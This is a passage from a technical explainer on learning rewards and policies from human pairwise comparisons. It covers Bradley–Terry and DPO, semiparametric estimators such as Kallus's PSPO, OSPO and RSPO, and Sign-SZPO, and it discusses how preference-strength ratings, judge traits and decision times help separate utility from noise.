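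Pukdee and colleagues tested their result on synthetic data. They took choice rates that followed a Bradley–Terry model and altered them so that no Bradley–Terry model could reproduce them, but in such a way that the closest model stayed the same. They then trained small neural networks on both versions:

| Comparisons | Error in choice rates, model correct | Error in choice rates, model wrong |
|---|---|---|
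| 128 | 6.9 points | 10.2 points |
| 8,192 | 4.3 points | 8.1 points |
| 131,072 | 2.8 points | 6.6 points |

The learned scores approached those of the closest model in both cases, but the error in the choice rates stayed much larger when the model was wrong. The experiment confirms that training converges to the closest model, but not that this model is a good guide to utility, because the researchers chose the alterations so that its scores would not change.

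The pairs that people compare also affect how well a reward model works on other responses. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four data sets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions. The test labels came from another reward model, not from people. The model trained on UltraFeedback agreed with those labels 82% of the time, while models trained on two data sets that emphasize safety agreed 74% and 75% of the time.

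Training the policy can create a similar mismatch. If people compared responses drawn from the reference policy, the fit gives little weight to responses that policy rarely produces, but training may make some of them common. The KL penalty limits this shift but doesn't eliminate it.

Pukdee and colleagues also describe a way of collecting data that guarantees a Bradley–Terry fit. Suppose that for each prompt the chosen response comes from one distribution, p₊, and the rejected response comes independently from another, p₋. The odds that A is the chosen response in a pair containing A and B are then

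( p₊(A)·p₋(B) ) / ( p₊(B)·p₋(A) )

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with log( p₊(y)/p₋(y) ) as the score of response y. For example, a developer might always label a strong model's response as chosen and a weak model's as rejected. If the strong model produces response A 6% of the time and response B 3%, while the weak model produces A 2% of the time and B 3%, A is the chosen response in 75% of the pairs that contain both.

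The formula fits perfectly in this example even though no one has compared any utilities. The score measures only how much more typical a response is of the strong model than of the weak one, so it would also reward a harmless verbal habit that the weak model lacks. By contrast, Pukdee and colleagues warn that Bradley–Terry may fit badly when someone produces the chosen response by editing the rejected one, because the two are then not independent.

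### When the order of responses is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model doesn't need accurate utility gaps if its purpose is to identify the best response, because any increasing transformation of the true reward picks the same one. They therefore propose a simpler method, training an ordinary classifier to predict from a single response whether an annotator chose it. The classifier's score reflects how often a response wins against the alternatives in the data, much like the Borda count.

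They compared this method with Bradley–Terry in over 12,000 runs, using three open language models of up to 8 billion parameters and fine-tuned versions of them. They used an existing reward model to label the preferences and added errors at random. To evaluate each learned reward model, they generated 500 responses to a prompt and used the reward model to pick one, a procedure called best-of-N sampling. The classifiers generally did better, and Bradley–Terry beat them only when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

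The simulated annotators chose the better response with a probability given by the logistic function of the utility gap, at the same noise scale for every pair. The Bradley–Terry model was therefore correct, so its disadvantage must come from limited data or from its implementation. These results don't show that classifiers cope better with a wrong link or with unequal noise. The evaluation also relied on best-of-N sampling, which uses only the order of the scores, so it couldn't detect errors in the sizes of the gaps between them.

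The same caution applies to their finding that comparing responses to different prompts produced better reward models than comparing responses to the same prompt. The gain was largest when responses to the same prompt were similar in quality. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more in utility, so the simulated annotators made fewer mistakes when comparing them. A person comparing a poem with a medical answer might make more mistakes.

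Training with a KL penalty depends on how much better one response is than another, as well as which is better. Suppose the reference policy gives response A 1% of the time and B 99% of the time, and A's reward is higher by 2. With β = 1, the best policy gives A 7% of the time. If a reward model ranked them correctly but put the gap at 6, the resulting policy would give A 80% of the time. Best-of-N sampling with 100 responses would give A 63% of the time whether the gap is 2 or 6, because it picks A whenever A is among the 100.

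According to Kallus, learning only which response in each pair is better yields a policy that is optimal for some reward that ranks the responses correctly. He considers this policy valuable even though it may differ from the best policy for the true reward. The difference disappears as β approaches zero, because the best policy then always gives the highest-scoring response.

A developer therefore needs only the order of the responses to each prompt to pick one from a list, or to train with almost no penalty for diverging from the reference policy. The developer also needs the relative sizes of the gaps in reward between responses to balance reward against that divergence, to compare getting one response for certain with getting a random one from a mixture of others, or to decide which prompts would gain most from further work.

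## Can a model be trained without assuming a noise distribution?

Reward models and DPO both use the logistic link, so they can learn the wrong utility gaps if the judges' noise has a different shape. Since the 1970s, econometricians have developed ways to estimate a choice model's weights without specifying that shape. Kallus adapts three of these methods to train policies.

The three methods below all start from the difference between a candidate policy's log-ratios for A and B, which is the index that DPO puts into a logistic curve. The first two estimate the curve from the data, and the third needs no curve because it uses only the order of the indices.

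### Fitting an increasing link along with the policy

Cosslett (1983), in *Distribution-Free Maximum Likelihood Estimator of the Binary Choice Model*, estimates the weights and the noise distribution together by finding the pair that makes the recorded choices most probable. The noise can have any distribution function. He proves that both estimates converge to the truth as the sample grows, provided the formula for utility is right.

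Kallus calls his version profiled semiparametric preference optimization, or PSPO. It gives each candidate policy the increasing curve that suits it best, and then picks the policy with the highest likelihood:

maximize over policies: max over non-decreasing Ψ of the average of log Ψ(index) when A wins and log(1 − Ψ(index)) when B wins

The inner problem is easy to solve. Suppose a candidate policy sorts the comparisons into four groups of 100 with indices of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, and A wins 55, 70, 60 and 85 times. The win rate falls from the second group to the third, so the best non-decreasing curve merges those two groups and gives both 65%. A policy that swapped their indices would need no merging, and its log-likelihood would be higher by 1.1.

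The training procedure alternates between the curve and the policy:

1. Compute the index of every comparison under the current policy.
2. Sort the comparisons by index and fit the curve, merging neighbouring groups wherever the rates are out of order.
3. Hold the curve fixed and adjust the policy by several gradient steps, so that the recorded choices become more probable.
4. Refit the curve and repeat.

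The best-fitting curve depends only on the order of the indices, so the likelihood does too. If the comparisons are varied enough, this order is enough to learn the relative sizes of utility gaps, because the gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps from A to B and from B to C. But optimization is difficult because a small change in the policy usually leaves the order unchanged, so the likelihood stays flat until two comparisons switch order, and then it jumps. The fitted curve is also a step function with no useful slope, so Kallus interpolates between its steps.

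He proves that the PSPO policy converges to the best permitted policy, but not how fast. Cosslett's *Efficient Estimation of Semiparametric Models by Smoothed Maximum Likelihood* (2005) smooths the likelihood to make this kind of search more tractable.

### Estimating the choice rate at each index

Klein and Spady (1993), in *An Efficient Semiparametric Estimator for Binary Response Models*, estimate the choice rate with a smooth curve instead of a step function. For each candidate index, they estimate how often A wins among comparisons with similar index values. They then choose the index whose estimated rates make the recorded choices most probable. Econometricians call this objective a quasi-likelihood because it uses an estimated choice rate in place of a known one.

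A wrong index lowers the quasi-likelihood by grouping comparisons that have different win probabilities. Suppose A wins 90% of the time on one kind of pair and 60% on another, and both kinds are equally common. The average loss is 0.50 per judgment if the index separates the two kinds, but it rises to 0.56 if the index gives both the same value, because the model must then predict 75% for each.

Kallus's version is called orthogonalized semiparametric preference optimization (OSPO):

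1. Compute the index of every comparison and divide by the standard deviation, so that the unit doesn't matter.
2. Predict each outcome with kernel regression, a weighted average of the other outcomes that gives more weight to comparisons with similar indices. Leave out the comparison itself, which would otherwise help to predict its own result.
3. Adjust the policy to make the recorded choices more probable under these predictions, and repeat.
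4. Reverse the sign of the final index if it is negatively correlated with the choices.

The last step is necessary because reversing every index leaves the same comparisons grouped together, so the quasi-likelihood is the same for the best policy and for one that produces the worst responses.

"Orthogonalized" refers to the method's low sensitivity to errors in the estimated curve. For any candidate policy, the true rate at each index is the best prediction one can make from that index, so small departures from it add little to the expected loss. If the true rate is 70%, predicting 80% adds 0.028 to the expected loss, but predicting 71% adds only 0.00024. The bound on the policy's error therefore contains the square of the curve's error, plus the curve's error multiplied by a term for how quickly that error changes with the index. Ignoring constants, a curve error of 0.05 contributes 0.0025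 through the squared term.

With a linear index, Klein and Spady's estimator has the smallest large-sample variance that a method can achieve without knowing the noise distribution. Cosslett (1987) had derived this limit to show how much information a researcher loses by not knowing the distribution. In Klein and Spady's simulations, their estimator was sometimes only modestly less precise than maximum likelihood under the correct distribution.

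The main drawback is practical, because the curve changes whenever the policy changes. *Indirect Estimation of Semiparametric Binary Choice Models* (2014) reports that researchers have found Klein and Spady's estimator difficult to implement, and proposes a simpler alternative.

### Comparing pairs of pairs

Aaron Han's maximum rank correlation estimator, from 1987, avoids estimating a curve. Kallus adapts it as ranking semiparametric preference optimization (RSPO). RSPO takes one comparison that the first answer won and another that the second answer won, and checks whether a candidate index is higher for the comparison that the first answer won. It selects the index that passes this check most often.

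If the link is symmetric, there is a simpler version. Let s be the candidate's utility gap between the chosen and the rejected answer, which is negative when the judge picked the answer that the candidate scores lower. For two comparisons i and j, the check becomes

s(i) + s(j) > 0

An upset, where s is negative, is acceptable if the candidate correctly predicts the winner of the other comparison with a larger gap.

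This makes the method sensitive to the sizes of gaps as well as their signs. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and C beats D 80% of the time. One candidate gives these pairs gaps of 1 and 2, and another gives them gaps of 2 and 1, so both predict the same winners. With one judgment of each pair, the larger gap determines the sign of the sum. The first candidate therefore passes whenever C wins (80% of the time), and the second passes whenever A wins (60% of the time), so RSPO favors the first.

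That preference is correct if the noise is the same for both pairs. If A and B were harder to compare, the second candidate could be correct, and more data would not fix the mistake.

Robert Sherman showed in 1993 that, for a linear index, the error of Han's estimator shrinks as n^(−1/2), where n is the number of comparisons. Its variance is generally larger than that of Klein and Spady's estimator. Kallus also proves a convergence rate for flexible policies, but his theorem concerns a policy that maximizes the share of pairs of comparisons passing the check. Gradient methods can't maximize that share directly because it changes in jumps.

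### Why the practical loss differs from the one in the theorem

In practice, Kallus replaces the pass-or-fail check with a smooth penalty, which gives a loss he calls pairs-of-pairs DPO:

average over i and j of log( 1 + exp(−(s(i) + s(j))) )

For each small batch, the developer computes s for every comparison, adds the values in every pair, and adjusts the policy to reduce the average penalty. A batch of B comparisons gives B² terms.

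The smooth penalty brings the logistic link back. Suppose one could choose the gap for every comparison freely. Let P and Q be the rates at which the first answer wins in two comparisons. The difference between their indices that minimizes the expected loss is

log( P/(1 − P) ) − log( Q/(1 − Q) )

so the ideal index for each comparison is its log odds, exactly as in DPO. These log odds are proportional to the true utility gaps only if the link is logistic.

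Kallus notes that general results on smooth penalties can connect this loss to his theorem. If a policy's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by ε, its error is at most of order ε^(1/4). But for a link that isn't logistic, ε may not shrink to zero with more data. For example, if the noise is normal and A beats B 70% of the time, as B does C, the log odds of A over C are 1.76, while the log odds of A over B and B over C add up to 1.69. A policy's gap between A and C must equal the sum of its gaps between A and B and between B and C, so no policy can match all three log odds.

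### Using only the sign of the utility gap

Unlike the methods above, Manski's maximum score estimator allows noise to vary freely from pair to pair, as long as its median is always zero. It chooses the weights whose predicted winners match the recorded choices as often as possible. In the example with rates of 60% and 80%, both candidates predict 70% of the choices correctly, so they tie. With a linear index, other comparisons can break the tie, because the weights must also predict the right winner when features conflict.

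The estimator pays for this generality with slow convergence. Suppose the estimated weights are off by a small angle δ. They then predict the wrong winner only for pairs near the line where judges split evenly, and the share of such pairs is proportional to δ. On those pairs, the choice rate differs from one half by an amount that is also proportional to δ. The expected loss in correct predictions is therefore proportional to δ². Chance variation in the same quantity is proportional to √(δ/n), because only a share δ of the n comparisons affects it. The estimator can't detect the error until the two are about equal:

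δ² ≈ √(δ/n), which gives δ ≈ n^(−1/3)

With a smooth loss such as DPO's, every comparison contributes a little information about the angle. The chance variation is then proportional to δ/√n, and the same calculation gives n^(−1/2).

Horowitz (1992), in *A Smoothed Maximum Score Estimator for the Binary Response Model*, speeds up the estimator by replacing the abrupt switch between right and wrong with a steep S-shaped curve:

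1. Fix the overall size of the weights, and choose a width for the curve that is smaller for larger samples.
2. Compute each utility gap between the chosen and the rejected answer, and use the curve to turn it into a score between 0 and 1.
3. Adjust the weights to raise the average score.
4. Start again from other weights, because the objective can have several local peaks.

The curve averages over pairs close to the dividing line, which reduces chance variation. It also adds some bias, which is small if choice rates change smoothly near the line. *Optimal Rates of Convergence of Parameter Estimators in the Binary Response Model* (Horowitz, 1993) gives the rate of convergence as n^(−h/(2h+1)), where h is at least 2 and depends on how smooth the choice rates and the distribution of features are. The rate is n^(−2/5) for h = 2 and approaches n^(−1/2) as h grows.

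The smoothed estimator is also approximately normally distributed in large samples, so standard tests are available. But Horowitz (1996), in *Bootstrap Critical Values for Tests Based on the Smoothed Maximum Score Estimator*, finds that in smaller samples a test's actual error rate can be very different from its stated one, and that resampling the data to set the threshold gives more accurate results.

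A developer could train a language model by maximizing Horowitz's smoothed score, and the sign estimator for people with different preferences works in much the same way. But Kallus gives no convergence theorem for this approach with flexible policies, because assuming that the noise has a zero median identifies only the order of a policy's responses. Replacing the score's S-shaped curve with the logistic loss would give DPO.

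### How much data the methods need

For flexible policies, the proven rates depend on how varied the policies' indices can be. Imagine a list of indices such that every index the policies can produce is within a distance ε of one on the list. The logarithm of the length of this list grows roughly as ε^(−p), and a larger p means a richer class. The table uses p = 2 and ignores logarithmic factors:

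| Method | May the noise vary freely between pairs? | Rate for a linear index | Rate for flexible policies, p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profiled likelihood (PSPO) | No | Converges | Converges, no rate proved |
| Quasi-likelihood (OSPO) | No | n^(−1/2), smallest possible variance | n^(−1/4) |
| Rank correlation (RSPO) | No | n^(−1/2), larger variance | n^(−1/12) |
| Maximum score | Yes, with median zero | n^(−1/3) | None |
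| Smoothed maximum score | Yes, with median zero | n^(−2/5) or better | None |

Halving the error takes 16 times as many comparisons at a rate of n^(−1/4) and 4,096 times as many at n^(−1/12).

The gap between OSPO and RSPO may be smaller in practice, because these rates are upper bounds on the error. The theorem for RSPO measures complexity by how many ways the policies can order comparisons. To compare the methods, Kallus converts OSPO's measure into this one, which raises the exponent from 2 to 3, so RSPO's true rate could be faster. OSPO's rate also requires a good enough estimate of the curve. If we know only that the link has a bounded slope, kernel regression contributes an error of about n^(−1/3), which would dominate for classes with p below 1.

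All these guarantees assume that the developer's search includes the best permitted policy. They also assume that training finds the exact optimum of each objective, which is unrealistic for neural networks.

### From a fitted index to a policy

PSPO, OSPO and RSPO determine the index only up to its unit, so the fitted policy may be far too cautious or too extreme. Kallus corrects this afterwards by combining the fitted policy π with the reference policy:

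new policy ∝ π_ref^(1 − 1/β) · π^(1/β)

Suppose the reference policy gives A and B equally often and the fitted policy gives A 90% of the time, or at odds of 9 to 1. With β = 2, the odds become √9 = 3 to 1, so the new policy gives A 75% of the time. The developer searches for the β at which the average divergence from the reference policy equals her budget. This search requires no further judgments, and using m prompts adds an error of about 1/√m.

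A language model produces a response one token at a time, and computing the exact mixture would require summing over all possible continuations. Kallus instead mixes the two models' scores for the next token. This is a good approximation when the fitted policy is close to the reference policy.

### Simulated judges with two-peaked noise

Kallus tested the methods with artificial judges whose link he could move away from the logistic. In the first experiment, the link was

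P(A over B) = ½·F( 4(gap − s) ) + ½·F( 4(gap + s) )

where F is the logistic function. When s = 0 this is an ordinary logistic link. When s is large, the noise has two peaks, as if every prompt contained the ambiguous instruction described earlier:

| Utility gap | A wins, s = 0 | A wins, s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 51% |
| 1 | 98% | 56% |
| 1.5 | 99.8% | 75% |
| 2 | 99.97% | 94% |

Each prompt was a list of 20 random numbers, with 10 possible responses. A small, randomly chosen neural network determined the rewards. The policies were networks of the same design, so that design could represent the best policy. Kallus trained each method on 1,000 comparisons, repeated the experiment 1,000 times, and compared the methods' average rewards at the same divergence from the reference policy.

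OSPO had the highest reward at every value of s. DPO did well at s = 0 and got worse as s increased. The pairs-of-pairs form of RSPO performed well under small departures from the logistic link but also got worse under larger ones. Kallus attributes this decline to its logistic penalty. PSPO did less well overall, but its performance barely changed with s.

OSPO outperformed DPO at s = 0, where DPO's link was correct, which suggests that robustness to the link isn't OSPO's only advantage. Kallus set the rewards to 10 times the log-ratios of the network that generated them, and the link multiplied the gaps between rewards by another 4. DPO therefore had to learn log-ratios 40 times as large as that network's, which may have slowed its training, while OSPO doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards.

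The second experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model. Kallus fine-tuned it on 2,000 UltraFeedback examples to create the reference policy, then generated two responses to each of 5,000 UltraFeedback prompts. A separate reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, scored the responses. He rescaled the score differences to a standard deviation of 1 and drew simulated choices from a similar two-peaked link.

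All the methods performed similarly when the link was logistic, and DPO again fell behind as the link became less logistic. This time RSPO did best of the three new methods, in that its results were less noisy than those of OSPO and PSPO. RSPO's advantage over DPO may have come from using each batch more fully. It is hard to attribute the advantage to freedom from the logistic link, since both losses have the same ideal gaps.

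The experiment was small, and Kallus advises reading its results qualitatively. He ran it four times and evaluated each policy on 64 of the training prompts. Each run took 100 gradient steps on batches of four, so those steps used about 400 of the 5,000 comparisons. To stabilize training, he mixed 5% of a logistic curve into the links for PSPO and OSPO.

Neither experiment used human labels. Within each run, the noise had the same distribution for every pair, so the results are evidence of robustness to the shape of that distribution, but not to a distribution that varies between comparisons.

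### Reinforcement learning with an unknown link

Kallus's methods learn from a fixed set of comparisons. *Provable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with an Unknown Link Function* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) instead uses a judge to compare new outputs throughout training. Its method also covers tasks such as controlling a robot, where an action can have random consequences and DPO's formula for the reward doesn't generally hold.

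Each round of their algorithm has three steps:

1. Add a small random vector v to the policy's parameters to create an altered policy.
2. Have each policy produce a batch of D outputs, and ask the judge which batch is better on average. Do this N times with new outputs.
3. If the majority of the N answers favours the altered policy, move the parameters in the direction of v. Otherwise, move them in the opposite direction.

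The algorithm never estimates how much better one policy is than the other, so it doesn't need to invert a link. The sign is enough because the average step points in the direction of steepest improvement. The components of v are drawn as independent standard normal variables, so its component along that direction is also standard normal. Reversing v whenever this component is negative raises the component's average from zero to √(2/π), or about 0.8, while the components in perpendicular directions still average zero.

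Individual steps are much less accurate. With 6,000 parameters, about the number in Zhang and Ying's robot controllers, v has a typical length of 77, of which only 0.8 is useful on average.

Batches matter because the policy with the higher average reward may lose most single comparisons. Suppose one policy always earns a reward of 1, and another earns 6 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1.2. A nearly noiseless judge who compares single outputs will prefer the second policy only 20% of the time. If she compares averages over batches of 10, she'll prefer it 62% of the time. But she must judge the average quality of 10 outputs, and Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may not do this accurately for large batches.

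Their guarantee concerns the gradient of the average reward, which is zero when no small change to the policy would improve it to first order. In the published version, *Sign-SZPO*, the expected size of the gradient after T rounds is at most of order

√d · ( √(H/T) + 1/(√σ′(0) · N^(1/4)) + √ε(D) )

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of parameters, H the number of actions in an episode, and σ′(0) the slope of the link at zero. The last term, ε(D), is the smallest difference between two policies that the judge can reliably detect from batches of D outputs, and it shrinks at least as fast as 1/√D. Halving the three terms in the brackets takes 4 times as many rounds, 16 times as many comparisons per round and, going by this bound, batches 16 times as large. The policy may also stop at a local optimum.

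The published version has a slightly better bound than the first version. A unit logistic link multiplies the middle term by 4 in the first version and by 2 in the published one. Both versions assume that the link is symmetric and the same for all comparisons.

In their main experiments, Zhang and Ying trained two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, for 1,000 rounds. In each round, 101 simulated judges compared a single pair of outputs, so N and D were both 1. The judges' link was either logistic or a straight line that levels off at 0 and 1. The table shows the average final return over 50 runs:

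| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with fresh comparisons | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Evolution strategy | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
| Zhang and Ying's earlier method | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |

The earlier method estimates the size of each difference by inverting a logistic link. It did slightly better than Sign-SZPO when that link was correct and worse when it wasn't.

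The wrong link probably doesn't account for the whole decline. The evolution strategy makes random changes to the policy and keeps whichever version the judges prefer, so it doesn't assume a link. Yet its return on Hopper fell by 415 when the judges changed, more than any other method's in the table. The linear judges were also less sensitive to small differences, because their link was less steep at zero than the logistic one, by 20% on Hopper and by a third on HalfCheetah. The experiment therefore changed both the shape of the noise and how informative close comparisons were.

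## What further data would separate utility from noise?

*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) cites a 2000 analysis by Buschena and Zilberman in which the data favoured theories that depart from expected utility if the noise was constant, but no other theory improved on expected utility if the noise could vary between choices. More choices of the same kind may not resolve this ambiguity, so researchers have turned to data on how strong people say their preferences are, who the judges are, how long they take to decide, and whether they answer the same way twice. Each kind of data removes some of the ambiguity but requires a new assumption.

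### Ratings of preference strength

Some developers ask judges how much better the chosen answer is, for example on a scale from 1 to 3. Khorasani and colleagues use these ratings in a version of DPO with a separate noise scale q(x) for each prompt. They convert each rating into a margin m, and consider the probability that A's total utility exceeds B's by more than m. With logistic noise this probability is F(s), where

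s = ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) − m ) / q(x)

Without the margin, doubling both the rewards and the noise scale would leave s unchanged. A margin of known size can rule out this rescaling, but only if the prompt has the right set of comparisons.

Suppose A is better than B by 2, B is better than C by 2, and the noise scale is 2. If all three margins are 1, the scores s are 0.5 for A over B, 0.5 for B over C and 1.5 for A over C. Adding the scores for A over B and B over C and subtracting the score for A over C cancels the rewards:

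0.5 + 0.5 − 1.5 = −(1 + 1 − 1)/q

so q must be 2. If the margin for A over C is 2 instead, its score is 1, and both sides are zero whatever q is. A noise scale of 1 with gaps of 1.5, 1.5 and 3 would then give the same three scores.

Their Theorem 4.1 gives the general condition. The scores determine the noise scale and the utility gaps unless each response can be given a number h such that every margin equals h(chosen) − h(rejected). For margins of 1, 1 and 2, the numbers 2, 1 and 0 work. One comparison per prompt is never enough, because a single margin m always equals the difference between m for the chosen response and 0 for the rejected one. In the training data from HelpSteer3, a collection of human comparisons with strength ratings, 22,112 of the 22,756 prompts have only one distinct pair of responses, and only 12 prompts have margins for which no such numbers exist.

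The theorem also assumes the scores are known, but a rating doesn't reveal them. It requires margins in units of reward, so a rating of 2 must mean the same difference in quality on a clear prompt as on a vague one. If judges instead give a 2 when they feel fairly sure, the margin is in units of noise and the score becomes the gap divided by q, minus m. Doubling both the rewards and the noise scale then leaves the score unchanged, so the ambiguity between utility and noise returns.

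Khorasani and colleagues checked that ratings carry some information. They held out one judge and looked at pairs where the other judges all chose the same response. The held-out judge agreed with the others 96% of the time when the others' average rating was 1.5 or less, and every time when it was higher. But the researchers note that a strong rating could reflect either a larger gap in reward or a gap that is larger relative to the noise.

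Because most prompts have one comparison, the method estimates the scale by pooling prompts:

1. Divide the prompts into five groups and train five auxiliary policies, each on four of the groups.
2. For every comparison, compute the implicit reward gap under the policy that did not train on that prompt.
3. Train a small network to predict q from features of the prompt, keeping q between 0.5 and 2. The fit tends to raise q where the gap falls short of the margin and lower it where the gap exceeds the margin.
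4. Fix the network and train the final policy with the resulting scales.

The fitted q therefore describes how the auxiliary policies differ from the margins, and those differences need not be due to noise in people's judgments. Khorasani and colleagues prove that a prompt whose responses vary more in length can get a larger q than an otherwise identical prompt. One variant of the method avoids this by dividing each response's log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response.

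The table shows how often four versions of the method beat ordinary DPO on HelpSteer3 prompts, counting each tie as half a win. All four use margins and start from the same 8-billion-parameter language model.

| Added to the margins | 400 prompts | 800 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.13% | 54.75% |
| Learned scale | 59.38% | 55.81% |
| Length normalization | 62.00% | 56.56% |
| Both | 68.00% | 65.31% |

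The 65.31% is the more trustworthy of the two best results, because Khorasani and colleagues selected the winning variant on the 400 prompts. On the 800 prompts, the learned scale adds about 9 points with length normalization and only 1 point without it, which is consistent with their argument that length distorts the fitted scale. But each figure comes from a single training run, and a reward model judged the responses. GPT-4.1 also compared the policies' answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. After adjustment for length, the selected variant won 21.6% of the time, compared with 17.8% for the same method with a constant scale and 16.4% for DPO.

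### Ratings as estimates of the choice rate

Judges' ratings can also stand for choice rates instead of utility gaps. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, propose telling judges that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the response. The label z is then 0.75, and the loss is

−z·log F(gap) − (1 − z)·log F(−gap)

Their only assumption about the labels is that they average to the true choice rate. For example, if 80% of people prefer A, 60% of judges could answer "better" (z = 1) and 40% "the same" (z = 0.5), since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

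The loss is linear in z, so its expected value depends only on the average label. With unlimited data, these ratings would therefore produce the same reward model as ordinary choices, and they provide no further information about the noise scale. But they require fewer judgments. In the example, the variance of a label is 0.06, compared with 0.16 for a choice between A and B, so a developer needs only three eighths as many labels as choices to estimate the 80% equally precisely.

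Liu, Pan and colleagues trained small reward models on simulated labels and tested them on a different data set. One model's accuracy rose from 76.7% with two possible labels to 80.2% with three and 81.0% with five. The labels came from a larger reward model and satisfied the assumption by construction, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can estimate how many others would agree with them. The paper also identifies some waste in current practice, since the developers of Llama 3 collected four levels of preference strength, then merged the top two and discarded the rest.

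### Information about the judges

If some judges are more reliable than others, a model that knows who made each judgment can give more weight to the reliable ones. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, let reliability depend on a judge's traits, such as age and education:

P(A over B) = F( ρ·(r(x, A) − r(x, B)) ), with ρ = z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + …

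Here z₁, z₂ and so on describe the judge, and the weights γ are unknown. The parameter ρ is positive and equals one over the judge's noise scale. The reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and response.

Estimating the reward weights with ρ fixed is ordinary logistic regression, as is estimating γ with the reward fixed. The algorithm therefore alternates between small improvements to the reward weights and to γ. The loss is not jointly convex in the two, so the proof of convergence requires starting values close enough to the truth. The squared error then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons.

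Giving z₁ a weight of exactly 1 sets the unit. Without this constraint, doubling every ρ and halving every reward would leave the choice rates unchanged. The constraint works only if the other traits don't reproduce z₁. If z₁ and z₂ were always equal, for example, changing γ alone could double every ρ. The judges' traits and the responses must also vary enough to estimate every weight, and the two sets of estimates must not interfere with each other too strongly.

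The most questionable assumption is that all judges share one reward function. Under this assumption, a difference in taste could appear as a difference in reliability, as Hess and Rose warned about models of this kind. A judge's estimated ρ can also be negative. Liu, Lu and Sun interpret this as non-expert or adversarial behaviour, but the judge might just want something different.

Liu, Lu and Sun applied the method to PRISM, constructing 42,306 comparisons from the scores that 1,500 people gave to chatbot responses. Estimated reliability was 0.28 higher for people aged 55 to 64 than for the baseline group and 0.20 higher for people somewhat familiar with language models, while fluency in English added only 0.01. The 95% interval for the 55 to 64 group, 0.277 to 0.289, is probably too narrow because the method treats comparisons as independent, although each person contributed about 28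 on average. In PluriHarms, by contrast, Ghafouri and colleagues found that personal traits explained almost none of the variation in their measure of consistency.

They also used the uncertainty in the reward estimates to choose among up to 128 responses to a prompt. In 17 of 20 comparisons, choosing the response with the highest lower confidence bound led to a better average score on a separate reward model than choosing the one with the highest estimated reward. Most gains were small, such as 249.7 against 244.3 for the basic method with 128 responses. Both policies in each comparison used the same fitted rewards, so the result supports using confidence bounds but doesn't test the model of reliability.

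### What decision times reveal

People tend to decide quickly when one option is much better and slowly when the two are close. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues (2021) use this regularity to infer preferences without assuming anything about the distribution of the noise except that it averages zero. They assume that the larger the difference in total utility, noise included, at the moment of choice, the faster the decision.

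Let p be the rate at which A beats B. Let G_A(t) be the share of the choices of A that people make within time t, and G_B(t) the same share for choices of B. The theorem says that if

G_B(t) ≤ ( p / (1 − p) ) · G_A(t) for every t

then u(A) ≥ u(B).

To see why, let D be the difference in total utility, A minus B, and let d be the size of difference that leads to a decision at time t. A person chooses A within time t when D is at least d, and B within time t when D is at most −d. Multiplying both sides of the condition by 1 − p therefore gives

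P(D ≤ −d) ≤ P(D ≥ d)

for every d. Large leads are at least as common for A as for B, whatever size counts as large, so the average of D cannot be negative. Since the noise averages zero, that average is u(A) − u(B).

Decision times would expose the earlier case in which A won 70% of the time although B was better by 1. A led by 1 in 70% of judgments and B led by 5.67 in the other 30%, so people would choose B much faster than A. The condition would then fail, because at p = 0.7 it allows choices of B to be only moderately faster. For example, if people make 30% of their choices of A within two seconds, the condition requires that they make at most 70% of their choices of B in that time.

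The theorem doesn't always give an answer. In the earlier example, 70% of people mildly liked the new option and 30% strongly disliked it, so it won 53% of comparisons despite a negative average utility. If everyone's noise is logistic with unit scale, D is below −3 in 16% of judgments and above 3 in 8%. Because so many of the rejections are quick, the theorem doesn't wrongly rank the option above the status quo. But it doesn't rank the status quo higher either, because the option wins more often overall. Applying the theorem to a population also requires people to take about the same time to judge the same difference. If the minority read faster, they would appear to have stronger preferences.

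When the noise is symmetric, the majority choice shows which option is better, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that decision times can then rank the sizes of utility gaps. Suppose A is better than B by g. B wins when the noisy utility difference D is below zero, which has probability 1 − p. By symmetry around g, D is above 2g equally often. These cases are the fastest (1 − p)/p of A's wins. The decision time at that percentile of A's wins therefore corresponds to a difference of 2g, so a shorter time means a larger gap.

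This works even if the noise is wider for some pairs. Suppose A beats B 80% of the time and C 60% of the time. The response times to compare are the 25th percentile for choices of A over B and the 67th percentile for choices of A over C. If these are three seconds and two seconds, the shorter time for A over C implies a larger utility difference, so B is better than C. Under constant noise, the choice rates would imply the opposite. The inference requires the same relationship between time and utility difference for both pairs, which fails if one pair takes longer to read.

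### Decision times in preference learning

Methods for learning preferences from decision times usually assume a specific process, the drift-diffusion model from psychology. A person comparing A and B accumulates evidence, which starts at zero, drifts towards A at a rate v equal to the utility gap, and also fluctuates randomly. She chooses A when the evidence reaches a barrier a, and B when it reaches −a. A more cautious person has a higher barrier. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use two standard results about this process:

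P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

average decision time = (a/v) · tanh(av)

The choice rate follows the Bradley–Terry formula with a noise scale of 1/(2a), so it determines only the product of the utility gap v and the barrier a. A's choice rate minus B's equals tanh(av), and dividing this difference by the average decision time gives the ratio v/a. The product and the ratio together determine v and a.

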